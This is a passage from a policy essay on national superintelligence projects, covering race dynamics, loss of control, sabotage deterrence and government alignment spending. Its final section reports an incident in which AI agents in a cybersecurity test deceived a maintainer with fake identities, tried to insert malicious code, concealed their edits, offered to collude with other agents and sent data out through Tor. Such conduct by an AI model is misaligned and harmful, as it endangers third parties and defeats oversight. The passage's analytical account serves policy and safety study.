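The same beliefs imply that losing control would be more dangerous and more likely. An AI that could defeat every army would be a mortal threat to its makers if it escaped. It would also have to improve extremely fast to gain such an advantage before anyone else caught up, so alignment methods that worked on last month's version might fail on this month's. A rich project could easily have enough money for alignment but too little time. Hendrycks and colleagues treat getting current models to follow instructions as a fairly well-defined technical problem, but steering a rapidly changing population of AIs as an open-ended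 one, in which each solution can create new difficulties.

Even a state that kept control of a superintelligence would face a third danger, because the few people running it could overpower the rest of the country. Katzke and Futerman therefore want a superintelligence to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. It would be unusual for an army to buy a system designed to refuse some of its orders, and the Pentagon excluded Anthropic partly because it feared a refusal.

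Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same, so even very imperfect verification could be enough. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

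The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for winning alone. A president who was confident of controlling the system, and who doubted that China would attack, might value winning alone at 12. Racing would then be the better choice whatever China did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons for a low number, but the outcome depends on the number that leaders believe.

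Risk compensation is possible here too. In another of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. So it goes ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5% would reverse the decision. But if American researchers first reduced the risk of losing control to 2%, the United States would go ahead despite the agreement.

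Critics can also reject the first belief. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Others expect spying to erase any lead. If either view is right, China has less reason to attack an American project, but the United States also has less reason to start one. The United States could still want better AI for its economy and armed forces, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

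Leaders might also take superintelligence seriously enough to fund it without fearing it. Rendall and colleagues think that skepticism among officials could reduce the risk of a preventive war but also lead officials to underestimate the risk of losing control of the AI. A government could then start a project without provoking an attack, but under the leaders least likely to fund alignment.

Verification may be harder than Katzke and Futerman suggest, because companies already build very large data centers for commercial models, and a satellite photograph of one does not show what its owner is training. Katzke and Futerman expect outsiders to distinguish a superintelligence project from most civilian AI work because only a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centers. They concede that their approach would also become harder if developers could spread training across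 many sites or get the same results with fewer chips.

### Would rivals sabotage it?

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a bid for dominance would provoke rivals, but they think this could keep the peace. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state has reason to stop a rival's superintelligence project because the rival might lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. The threatened state could secretly disrupt the training or, at the extreme, attack the data centers. Every government knows this, which should deter them all from bidding for dominance.

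They believe this already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep the situation stable, they want governments to make clear how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside those centers.

If they are right, spending more on alignment would do little to protect a national project from attack. A rival would have at least as much reason to attack a superintelligence that reliably did what Washington wanted as one that didn't. The project's leaders might even cut alignment work to finish before the attack came. But a credible threat could instead stop anyone from starting, which would give researchers more time.

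Sabotage may not work well enough to deter anyone. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a project, and they cite an article by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney whose title says that mutual sabotage "probably won't work". Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a cyberattack might set them back only a few weeks. Sabotage is also hard to time. A state can retaliate after an unmistakable nuclear attack, but it has to sabotage a superintelligence project before the project succeeds, and it can only guess when that will be. If it acts too soon, it may start a war over an ordinary commercial model.

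Bombing data centers would do more lasting damage, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over research. They add, however, that the United States did risk nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis. They also say a race could make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Governments therefore can't ignore the threat of an attack, but it may not be credible enough to rely on.

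A national project would also be an easier target than several companies. Katzke and Futerman warn that extreme security would probably concentrate the work, leaving it more exposed to a single attack.

### What governments spend on alignment

Public budgets are an imperfect test of these arguments. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-known example of a state paying for AI safety. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* covers AISI's 2025 funding settlement, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) covers the additions announced that October. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, compares AISI's annual budget with its American counterpart's. AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund for outside researchers that the institute leads.

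| Spending | Amount | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 Spending Review | £240 million | Research on what advanced AI can do and how it affects society, and the development and testing of safeguards | Civil Service World |
| AISI, annual budget | About £66 million | All of the institute's work | Mint |
| AISI, October 2026 Budget | £120 million extra | General funding for the institute | Professional Security |
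| Alignment Project, first round | Over £27 million | Grants for alignment research, partly from companies, charities and other governments | AISI |
| National Agentic Security Unit, October 2026 Budget | £40 million | Investigating and responding to incidents with rogue AI agents | Professional Security |
| American counterpart of AISI, annual budget | $10 million | All of the agency's work | Mint |
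| British Army drones, October 2026 Budget | £400 million | Equipment, only some of which is likely to involve AI | Professional Security |
| Pentagon AI research and development, fiscal year 2020 | $5 billion | Military AI of all kinds, by one estimate | Scharre |

Only the Alignment Project funds alignment research exclusively. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million, AISI reports, and funded more than 60 projects at roughly £450,000 each. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund is now closed to applicants, and AISI says it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers deciding whether to make a career of alignment would want more regular funding.

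The institute also employs alignment researchers, so Britain spends more than £27 million on alignment. DSIT, the ministry that AISI belongs to, says the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models. Much of that testing concerns what criminals could do with a model, and the latest Budget has a similar emphasis. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists more than £415 million for AI security, and the largest item is £165 million for protection against biological threats.

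Britain gives its institute roughly nine times as much as the United States gives its own, at mid-2025 exchange rates. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that the White House had called for similar funding a week before the British announcement. But NSPM-11 sets no budget for alignment research, and it is unclear how much American defense bodies spend on comparable work.

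On these figures, military spending is far larger. The Army's drone money is about 15 times the Alignment Project's first round, and the Pentagon's estimated AI research budget for 2020 was 500 times the American institute's current annual funding. Neither ratio measures how much a state values alignment, because drones are expensive to make, while researchers mostly need salaries and computing power. The American figures are also years apart, and part of the Pentagon's budget may have paid for making its systems more reliable.

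Governments do respond when something goes wrong. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that Britain pledged an extra £120 million after incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models put governments under pressure. The Pentagon also set numerical limits on nuclear risk after accidents.

Companies seldom publish what they spend on alignment, so government spending can't be compared directly with theirs. British spending is also weak evidence of how a national project would behave, because AISI tests other organizations' models and doesn't build its own. Funding the institute doesn't take resources from a British superintelligence project or delay a British weapon. Funding safety research without such tradeoffs is much easier for a government than holding back a system it wants.

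An American project could easily outspend everyone on alignment and still be more dangerous than a company's. If it cost $100 billion and 1% went to alignment, that would be $1 billion, nearly 30 times the Alignment Project's first round. But it would also build a more powerful system. If a project used ten times as much computing power for safety as a company but built a system with four times the performance, its odds of avoiding disaster would be about a fifth lower than the company's, according to Jensen and colleagues' formula with θ = 1 and α = 0.5.

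### An accident at the safety institute

AISI has no product to sell and no foreign rival to beat, and its job is to find dangerous behavior in AI. Yet it had a serious incident of its own in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. The institute ran seven models 122 times in total. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

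In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

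AISI had given the agents internet access, so they did not escape from a sealed environment. Some also had faulty instructions, which led them to believe they could not solve the challenge within its limits. But in some runs, agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

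The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then shut everything down quickly. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, a risk it had accepted with earlier, weaker models. It admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction.

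OpenAI made much the same mistake that month when it did not run its monitors on the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Two organizations with very different incentives both failed to watch dangerous tests closely enough, so some carelessness probably comes from habit and trust in past results. A government project would not get rid of that kind of carelessness by ignoring profit. One incident isn't enough to tell whether state bodies are more or less careful than companies on average.

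AISI responded to the incident better than it had prepared for it. It published an account, asked METR for an independent review, and informed GitHub, where the agent had submitted the code. It is adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. A classified military project might have kept its agents off the public internet, which would have protected the maintainer. But if one of its agents deceived the project's staff, no outside maintainer would be there to catch it, and the public might never find out.
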